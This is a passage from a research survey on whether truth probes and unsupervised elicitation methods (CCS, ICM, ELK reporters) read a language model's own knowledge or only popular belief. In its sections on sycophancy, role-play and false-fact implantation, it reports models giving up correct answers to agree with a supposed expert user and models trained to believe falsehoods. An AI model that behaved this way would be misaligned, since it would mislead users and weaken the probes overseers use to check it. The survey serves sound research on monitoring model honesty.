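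These replies address the objection about grammar but not the one about popularity. People who think Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't, so a probe that tracked popular belief would also handle negation correctly.

### Claims that few people know

Obscure facts can help distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks public belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested sixteen open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their statements included uses of medicines, such as the claim that PR-104 is indicated for treating tumours. Most people have no opinion about PR-104, so a probe that labels such claims correctly can't just be tracking public belief. It could still be tracking what most of the relevant text asserts, since the statements came from a drug database and the experts and the text presumably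 agree on them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also included statements about invented things, such as a drug called Alostat, which no model could have learned about. Common probes that sort statements into only true and false, including the difference-in-means probe, often placed these confidently in one category or the other. They argue that such probes rest on three mistaken assumptions:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction.
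- The labels that people give to statements match what the model has learned.
- The last token of a statement carries the signal.

The middle assumption matters most for expert minority views. If a model learned a popular mistake from its training text and never learned the correct answer, researchers who label the correct answer "true" will train the probe to detect a distinction that the model doesn't represent.

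Their own method uses every token and has separate probes for true, false and neither. It generalised better to other subjects than the older probes did. Steering with its truth direction also affected the correct word more than random words of the same length. The standardised difference was 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the difference-in-means direction. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so a low truth score does not necessarily mean that a model represents a claim as false.

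Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same subjects and the same kind of probe to test how firmly sixteen models separate true statements from unfamiliar ones. They trained one probe with the statements about invented things labelled "not true" and another with those statements labelled "true". The second probe rejected up to 32.7% of the true statements that the first had accepted. When they put 100 of the invented statements in the prompt, models reversed up to 36.3% of their earlier correct judgements. Statements from well-known fiction caused fewer reversals.

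These figures are the worst cases. Only the labels used to train the probes changed, while the activations stayed the same, so the probe result does not show a change in any model. It shows that true statements and unfamiliar ones lie close together in the activations. An expert claim that appears in very little text might therefore be hard to separate from an invented one, although Dies and colleagues did not test this.

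### Claims in unfamiliar wording

The accuracy of truth probes also depends on how a statement is worded. Haller and colleagues altered statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar the new wording was by its perplexity, which rises as a model assigns a text lower probability. They trained new probes for each version, so any loss of accuracy meant that true and false statements had become harder to separate, not just that an old probe had failed on new text.

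On the original simple statements, the probes for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar, and the same happened on TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. Across models, the slope of the decline ranged from −0.07 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 to −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where 0 would mean no loss. The 8-billion-parameter model's representations were no more stable when the test included only questions it normally answered correctly.

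Typos don't change whether a claim is true or how many people believe it, so they wouldn't affect a probe that measured either property perfectly. Some of the loss may come from the model failing to understand damaged text, but the result suggests that familiar wording contributes to the signal. The signal could therefore be weaker for expert views expressed in language that is rare outside the specialty. However, Haller and colleagues found that subjects with more familiar wording were not consistently more robust, so the amount of text on a subject can't be the whole explanation.

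### Conflicts with a user or with new text

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical claims. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

The probes largely failed on sycophantic answers, where a model gives up its answer to agree with a user. To produce these, Ying and colleagues asked science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert, such as someone with a doctorate from Berkeley, who preferred a different answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55 in distinguishing cases where the model switched from those where it kept its answer.

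The probes did about as badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as a lie in this setting, because it went against what the user expected. Since this reverses the labels, a probe that tracked truth should have scored close to 0, and one that tracked obedience to the prompt should have scored close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

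A probe trained on all the kinds of data together performed well on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject may find a mixture of the two. This is plausible and explains why some studies find a universal truth direction while others find several. But the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind it was tested on, including sycophancy, so its success does not show that it would work on a new kind of conflict, such as one between experts and the public.

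Post-training seems to make the separation worse. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. This is discouraging for anyone looking for expert views in a finished assistant, though a model that gives in to one user is not necessarily following the majority.

Conversation can also make probes less reliable for simpler reasons, such as the change in format. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on plain statements about cities and translations can perform poorly in chat. In the role-play study, a similar probe still ranked true statements above false ones in chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 in one model and 0.99 in another, but its scores shifted as a whole. A fixed cutoff can therefore fail even if the probe's direction still separates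 true statements from false ones.

A more direct test is to change the text that a model learns from and see whether the probe's output changes too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained further to accept false facts. Truth probes mostly classified these facts as true when they appeared as answers to multiple-choice questions, and did so less strongly in chats. The probes therefore reflect what a model has learned from text, even where the text is wrong. A belief detector should do this, since a person who had read only false reports would believe them too. But a truth probe can't correct for a popular mistake that dominates the training text.

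### When a representation counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The last column of the table covers whether a record of what most people believe would also meet them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Would a record of popular belief pass? |
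|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right on questions the model should know | Yes, on settled questions |
| Coherence | Consistent when a claim is reworded, negated or combined with others | Mostly |
| Uniformity | Readable in the same way across subjects | It could |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Probably, since knowing popular beliefs helps to predict text |

Herrmann and Levinstein make this point about accuracy and coherence, so they consider neither sufficient alone. For example, methods that search for consistent answers without using labels could find what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein hope that uniformity and use will rule out more candidates, but neither criterion is obviously harder for a record of popular belief to meet.

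They also considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training text, which is closer to asking whether a claim is well supported. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. This limits the test to settled questions, and they list the benefits of multivitamins for most people as one of the claims it must exclude.

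Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to several models. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probe directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts, such as those that define a belief by the role it plays.

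Ying and colleagues found that steering their model along subject-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The direction that is easiest to detect across subjects may therefore not be the one the model uses to produce its answers.

Testing for coherence might still help to detect when a model is representing majority opinion. If 60% of people accept one disputed claim and 60% accept an unrelated one, about 36% accept both. A model that marked a claim as true whenever most people believed it would accept each claim separately but reject the two joined by "and". Researchers could look for this pattern without knowing whether either claim is true. But the test would miss a model that stored the percentages themselves, because 60%, 60% and 36% are also consistent probabilities for two independent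 claims and their conjunction.

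## Looking for a model's knowledge without labelled answers

Supervised truth probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false, so they copy any mistakes in the labels. In Simons and Chabris's survey, 82.7% of Americans accepted the claim about amnesia. A majority vote of five randomly chosen Americans would mislabel that claim about 96% of the time, and a larger group would be even more likely to get it wrong. A probe trained on many such labels would detect what the public believes. It would also seem to work, because researchers would test it against more labels from the same people.

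Labels fail when the labellers share an error, as with a popular misconception. Scattered mistakes do much less damage because a majority vote cancels most of them. Researchers could hire experts instead, but they would have to choose the right ones, and any errors the experts share would remain. Several teams have therefore tried to find out what a model knows without using labels.

### What the model knows and what a person would believe

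The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the general problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The camera image would look normal, but the AI's internal state might contain the information that the diamond was gone. ARC asked how to train a "reporter", a component that reads this internal state and answers people's questions about what really happened. The post announcing the report, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

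People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's internal state implies, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person looking at the camera image would believe. Both output "safe" when the diamond is safe. When the thief's screen is up, only the direct translator outputs "gone". If people can't spot the screen, they can't include the right answer in the training data, so both reporters fit that data equally well.

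ARC offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals, but it found a way for each of the main approaches to fail. One approach rewarded reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the camera image is the same. ARC replied that a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the image. These counterexamples show that a bad reporter could pass the test, but they don't show that training would produce one.

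The same problem arises with expert minority views. A reporter that simulated the public would report that people with amnesia forget their own names, while one that simulated memory researchers would report that they don't. The researchers' answer is right, but simulating researchers from the late 1970s would give a wrong answer about flashbulb memories. Neither the right answer nor the wrong one would show what the model itself had concluded from the evidence.

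### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a practical method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It relies on a rule of logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to follow this rule. The method works as follows:

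1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference between the two words themselves.
4. Fit a probe that converts each version's activations into a probability that the version is true, choosing the weights that minimise a loss.

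If the probe gives the "Yes" version probability $p^+$ and the "No" version probability $p^-$, the loss for that question is

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could minimise this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term is small only when at least one probability is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

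The loss stays the same if every $p^+$ is swapped with its $p^-$, so CCS sorts questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate. This requires some labels, though they also describe a way to choose without them.

The tests of CCS used ten datasets, which covered tasks including review sentiment, article topics, question answering and common sense. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were little affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model was still 83.8% accurate. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the unusual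 format, rather than the wrong answers, may have caused the drop.

None of the ten datasets was designed around questions that most people get wrong, so a probe that reads what most people would say could score just as well.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that does not rely on logic. They took the difference between the activations for the two versions of each question and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This method was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS. They concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning one that varies strongly in the activations and is therefore easy to find. But the result raises the possibility that CCS works only when truth is the most salient feature.

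### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, and let $h$ be 1 when the question has it and 0 when it doesn't. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a loss of

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

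The property could be whether most people would answer "Yes", or whether the question contains an even number of words. A probe that read only that property would have a perfect loss. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Simple probes may not be able to read every such property, and training may not find the ones that can.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what training finds in practice. They added "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, then ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The unlabelled methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The PCA probe and many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

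In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced a character, Alice, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The CCS and PCA probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations contained the actual sentiment, but the unlabelled methods had not found it.

The prompt describes Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies. Her opinion is therefore both the expert view and the popular one, and the experiment can't show which of these made it salient. It may have been neither, because Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could just be detecting whether the last word of the prompt, "positive" or "negative", matches the word Alice used.

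A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question. The task was to pick the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. The PCA probe mostly gave the correct answer.

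Farquhar and colleagues also tested the unlabelled methods on TruthfulQA. On Chinchilla, the methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included the Professor Smith instructions that Lin and colleagues had used, with or without the professor. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a probe for knowledge should not depend on such details. But these instructions warn against common myths, so they may have made the difference between myth and fact more salient, or led the model to write as a more careful character. The differences between prompts were less consistent in other models.

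They expect better methods to have the same problem. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These sets of beliefs are each roughly consistent, so adding more rules of logic to the search would not exclude them.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to fix the problem by changing the third step of CCS. They averaged the activations for the two versions of each question, which should cancel out the difference between the true version and the false one. They then grouped questions with similar averages and subtracted the mean activations of each group instead of those of the whole dataset. If the prompts with "Banana" form one group and those with "Shed" another, this removes the effect of the two words before the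 search begins.

The table gives the accuracy of probes on Mistral-7B, an open model, for the reviews with distractions. Laurito and colleagues used various pairs of random words in place of "Banana" and "Shed".

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
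| Probe trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about companies. On three models, CCS was highly accurate with or without cluster normalisation, so there was no failure for the normalisation to correct. Alice's stated opinion also had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The failure to reproduce the company result matters more here, because an opinion that the model has to infer is closer to a popular belief than one written in the prompt. The evidence that CCS picks up such unstated opinions therefore comes from a single study, in which only about half the probes did so.

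Cluster normalisation would probably not remove popular belief. It removes features that are the same in both versions of a question, such as an added word. But if "Yes" is the popular answer to a question, then one version gives the popular answer and the other doesn't, just as one is true and the other false. The method cannot remove one difference and keep the other. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates. On a dataset with many common misconceptions, the PCA probe's accuracy rose from 66% to 79% with the Professor Smith prompt, and cluster normalisation made no difference.

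### Right answers beneath wrong ones

A search is only useful if the right answer is still in the activations when the model gives a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to test this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 models that answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. (This Alice, unlike the earlier one, is reliable.) When judging addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 14 = 47.

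Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones, where the model's own answers were wrong. A probe that followed Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions had an AUROC of 0.87. The best probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between them. When the training questions weren't limited to easy ones, the best probe closed 89% of the gap.

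The correct answers were easiest to read in the middle layers. In later layers, some probes followed whatever the model was about to output. Churina and colleagues found a similar pattern using the logit lens, with false answers overtaking the correct ones mainly near the end of the network.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But half of these models' roles required right answers, and the names in the prompt showed clearly when to give them. A model trained on popular misconceptions would lack this advantage, and it might represent an expert view much more weakly if that view is rare in the training text and has no clear marker.

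One of Bob's rules looks much like a real misconception. Bob believes that the capital of a region is always its largest city, so he would name New York City as the capital of New York State. But the models largely failed to learn this rule. A probe that followed Bob had an AUROC of 0.89, almost as high as the 0.93 for Alice, so there was hardly any gap to recover.

The methods that don't need labels did worse. CCS and the PCA method each recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, including Bob's, CCS recovered 15% and the PCA method 36%. Adding questions that nobody can answer made both methods less accurate, although their supposed benefit is that they can learn from such questions.

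Models can also retain information that never appeared in their training text. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. But they knew what sort of thing they were looking for, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown expert view.

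### Labels that predict one another

A newer method uses the model's predictions and leaves its activations alone. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximisation, or ICM. It searches for a set of true and false labels that make sense together according to the model. For a set of statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

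$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled statements}) - I$$

The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others. $I$ is the number of logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and sometimes if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck early on. At the end, the researchers train the model on its own labels.

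The results on TruthfulQA were remarkably good. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters at judging whether answers were true:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CCS, with no labels | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o's judgements | 81.9% |
| ICM, with no labels | 90.9% |
| The correct labels | 92.0% |

Wen, Ankner and colleagues found this result suspiciously good, so they removed the correct labels from their files and ran the experiment again. One of them also reproduced the findings separately with different code and a different model.

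This is the best evidence so far that a search without labels can favour truth over popular belief, since TruthfulQA consists of questions that some people answer wrongly. It isn't conclusive, though. Labels that marked every denial as true would also be easy to predict from one another, and Namjoo and colleagues showed that many correct TruthfulQA answers can be identified from negation alone. The model may also have seen the questions, or articles debunking the myths, during training.

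In a second test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts was by a male author, a task people do poorly. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80%, roughly the same as training on the correct labels. A model can therefore be right where the people who would label its data are wrong. But the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct answers may have been well represented in the training text, unlike an expert minority view.

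Wen, Ankner and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, and they conclude that it can't draw out a concept that is not salient to the model. No method could have succeeded here without labels, because nothing in the task revealed the preference. Unlike this private taste, an expert view concerns a question with a correct answer. But the failure shows that ICM finds labels that fit the model's existing understanding of the question. If a model understood "true" as roughly "generally accepted", ICM would label claims by whether they are generally accepted.

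Another result supports this. Wen, Ankner and colleagues changed some of the correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels, and the model did worse with it than with ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels match the model's own understanding better. If so, the mistakes in ICM's labels are ones the model would make consistently, which are harder to notice than random mistakes.

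### Stress tests

Most of these methods look good on datasets where truth is the most obvious difference between statements. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where truth is not the most obvious difference. They tested CCS, PCA and a prompting method that repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous answers. Earlier work had found that this prompting method was about as accurate as ICM and used much less compute. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled examples, which were number comparisons taken from Marks and Tegmark's work.

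Their first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, and the task is to decide which is better. In the altered version, the prompt adds that a professor gave a certain answer, which matches one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods on Llama 3.1 8B by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is simply more salient than the other two cues. Cluster normalisation made little difference to CCS or PCA on these problems.

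A professor's opinion is normally good evidence, so it is reasonable for a model to give it some weight. The problem is with the methods, which are meant to detect the model's assessment of the mathematics but partly detect the professor's answer instead. Because the cue comes from an authority, this test can't show what would happen if a crowd disagreed with an expert.

The second dataset, LIAR, is a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. It is closer to the problem of popular belief because the distracting feature, political leaning, was already in the statements rather than added for the experiment. Canavan and colleagues used labels for whether each statement was accurate and whether it was left-wing, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy,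 as they should. When the prompt asked about factual accuracy, almost every method's answers still matched political leaning better.

The exception was a group of methods that combined the top 128 or 256 PCA directions, whereas standard PCA keeps only the most salient one. Canavan and colleagues hoped that at least one of these directions would track truth even if the most salient one didn't. They combined the directions in two ways. One was a running vote, which reversed a direction if, on more than half of the examples, it disagreed with those already included. The other gave more weight to directions that did well on the easy number comparisons.

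The LIAR result has another possible explanation. Many political claims concern obscure votes or statistics, and a model with 8 billion parameters may not have learned whether they are accurate. If so, its activations contained little information about truth. That would still be a problem in practice, because the methods returned political leaning without any sign that they had failed to detect truth.

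Ensembles didn't solve the problem in general. On comments from news sites, every method except the prompting method, including the PCA ensembles, tracked whether a comment was toxic at least as closely as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe using both the CCS loss and the easy labelled examples. They found that ensembles and easy labels sometimes helped, but no method was reliable across their tests.

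The mix of correct and incorrect statements used for training matters too. When all the training solutions to the mathematics problems were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with an even mix. Subtracting the average activations probably removes the truth signal in this case, because every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Surprisingly, training on only incorrect solutions did not make them worse. Someone searching for expert views could not check this mix, because they would have no labels.

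Canavan and colleagues also mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions. They scored each method on this from 0 to 100%, where 50% means the method's scores are spread out equally for both. No method reached 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. High confidence on a disputed question is therefore poor evidence that the model knows the answer.

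### When popularity is more salient than truth

None of these experiments measured how popular each answer was, so it is unknown whether popularity is usually more salient than truth. The results on TruthfulQA suggest that truth can be the more salient feature in a fairly large model, while those on LIAR show that another feature can be more salient than truth in a smaller one.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the activations for a question vary along two directions at right angles. They move by 2 units one way or the other depending on whether "Yes" is the correct answer, and by 3 units depending on whether it is the popular answer. The two answers agree on 90% of questions, and each is "Yes" half the time. Let $t$ be +1 if the correct answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let $c$ be the same for the popular answer. PCA then finds a direction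 that gives each question a score of about

$$1.04\,t + 2.56\,c$$

When the expert and popular answers conflict, the popular one always determines the sign of the output. This probe is right on 90% of questions and wrong on every popular misconception, even though the activations contain the correct answer to all of them. If truth moved the activations by 3 units and popularity by 2, the two weights would swap and the probe would get every question right. A modest difference in salience can determine whether the search finds a probe that always gives the expert answer in these conflicts or one that never does.

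The correct answer is still recoverable in the unfavourable case. The second most salient direction gives a score of about $1.71\,t - 1.56\,c$, which has the right sign on every question, though by only a small margin when the two answers agree. An ensemble that includes such directions can use them, which may be why the PCA ensembles did better on LIAR.

To pick out the right direction, researchers would still need labelled questions on which the popular answer is wrong, mixed with ordinary ones. Easy questions such as number comparisons aren't enough, because their popular answer is also correct, so both directions give the right answer.

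## What a historical figure believed and what is true

For many questions, the answer people once accepted was wrong and the correct one is now well known. In 1882, educated people believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether. Physicists have since abandoned the idea, and a modern model's training text includes both the Victorian view and its correction. Researchers can therefore ask a model to play Charles Darwin and check whether it only generates the claim that the aether exists, or also starts to represent that claim as true.

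Sturgeon, Africa and Black ran this test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write two kinds of false statement for each character. "Era-believed" statements are ones the character would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. "Era-false" statements cover similar topics, but the character would have rejected them. Darwin, for example, would have rejected the claim that light crosses any distance instantly, because astronomers had disproved it long before. Both kinds are false today, so a probe that tracked only truth should score them alike.

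There were 15 characters, with 120 statements of each kind for each one. Ten were real people, ranging from Herodotus to Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the main tests on Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used four methods to make a model adopt a character:

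- System prompt: instructions describe the character's identity, period, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- Examples: the prompt contains up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name.
- Fine-tuning: the model trains on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.
- Character training: the model learns from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then from the character's reflections on itself.

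Llama identified itself as the character in 100% of test replies with the system prompt and 98.4% after fine-tuning, but in only 50.4% with 32 examples. Fine-tuning probably taught the model little about the aether directly, because every character answered the same 300 questions and the published sample questions are personal, such as which smell brings back a memory.

### How far the probe scores moved

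Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark. Because a chat format can shift all of a probe's scores together, they rescaled the scores so that known falsehoods averaged 0 and known truths averaged 1. They also trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model, in case fine-tuning had changed the truth direction.

On this scale, fine-tuning raised the scores of era-believed statements by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in Qwen. In Llama they ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths that the character would have accepted. The era-believed statements must have scored about 0.38 in Llama before the role-play began, so most of the 0.43 does not reflect partial belief from playing Darwin or any other character.

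Before rescaling, the scores differ between the two kinds of falsehood. The table gives the average change in Llama at layer 30.

| Statements | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any period | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| True, and accepted in the character's time | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| False, and rejected in the character's time | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| False, but accepted in the character's time | −0.91 | −0.07 |

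Every score fell, even for simple facts, so the general drop doesn't mean the model had come to doubt the statements. But scores for era-believed falsehoods fell least. At layer 56, which Sturgeon and colleagues used for their main result, these scores fell by 0.93 less than those for era-false statements after fine-tuning and 0.86 less with the system prompt. They fell less for all 15 characters under both methods.

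These figures can't be compared with the rise of 0.05 because the units differ. The finding also depends on how the scores are calibrated. With retrained probes and the 0-to-1 scale, the average difference after fine-tuning was −0.029 at the same layer, which slightly favours the falsehoods the characters would have rejected. A different calibration at layer 30 gave +0.08, with 14 of 15 characters positive. Fine-tuned role-play may therefore give era-believed claims a small advantage, but the agreement across all 15 characters makes this look more certain than it is.

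Character training had a larger effect. On the 0-to-1 scale, era-believed claims in Llama gained 0.201 relative to era-false ones at layer 56, and all 15 characters showed a gain. Measured with the original probe, the gain was only 0.04, but character training had turned the truth direction far from its original position. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction and recalibrated only the scale, the gain was 0.39 and again appeared in all 15 characters, so some of the shift is probably real. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, leads to broad misbehaviour. In the Llama version, falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

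### Whether the model stands by the claim

A model that had adopted Darwin's view of light should defend it and use it in later reasoning. To test whether the model would defend such a view, Sturgeon and colleagues started a conversation in which it had already asserted a claim believed in the figure's era, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." To test whether it would use the view in reasoning, they separately asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

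| Model and method | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama, character training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, character training | 41.6% | 53.8% |

The fine-tuned Llama defended a claim 64.9% of the time when it was true and the character would have accepted it, so it did not give in to every mention of experts. It defended falsehoods that people in the character's era believed 14.2% of the time, and falsehoods that they would have rejected 0.5% of the time. The character's beliefs therefore made some difference, but the truth of the claim made much more. The model often withdrew a false claim while still speaking in character.

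The probe scores also correlated weakly with the behaviour on individual claims (correlation 0.21). The fine-tuned models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Part of this relationship may arise because plausible claims both score higher and are easier to defend.

### Telling a model that something is true

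Slocum, Minder and colleagues developed these behavioural tests in *Believe It or Not* to find out how deeply a model accepts a false fact. They checked whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it the same way as things it learned normally. Their 24 false facts ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a new league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

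They compared a persuasive prompt with training on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Both methods worked in everyday tasks. For example, a model that accepted that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. But when another model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it, while the trained model mostly kept it unless the fact was absurd. Having the trained model reason longer had almost no effect.

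A truth probe alone would not have revealed this difference, because standard probes mostly classified both prompted and trained-in falsehoods as true, and the correct facts as false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate method, which trains a model to accept whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but the model abandoned them more easily than trained-in beliefs when challenged.

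A persuasive prompt can reverse how a probe classifies an ordinary fact, but a prompt to play Darwin hardly changes how a probe classifies claims about the aether. One possible explanation is that the persuasive prompts contained arguments about what is true, while the role-play prompts only specified who was speaking. A model could treat the argument as evidence and the role as a change of author. Neither team tested this, and the statements they used also differed in other ways.

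In a stricter test on a model with 8 billion parameters, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate the implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's training data ended. This suggests that probes might also miss popular misconceptions, which are plausible and appear in many training documents. But the researchers added few documents that contradicted the falsehoods, whereas training text about real misconceptions often includes corrections.

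### Two explanations of the role-play result

The role-play results suggest that a model can track what Darwin believed while keeping its own estimate of what is true. In the role, the model says that the aether exists, but the probe score for that claim hardly rises, and the model usually backs down when challenged. A separate probe distinguished era-believed from era-false statements with 95.2% accuracy, along a direction almost unrelated to truth. Fine-tuning also did not specifically lower the scores of truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone living before the 1850s. Those scores should have fallen if the model had adopted the character's whole worldview.

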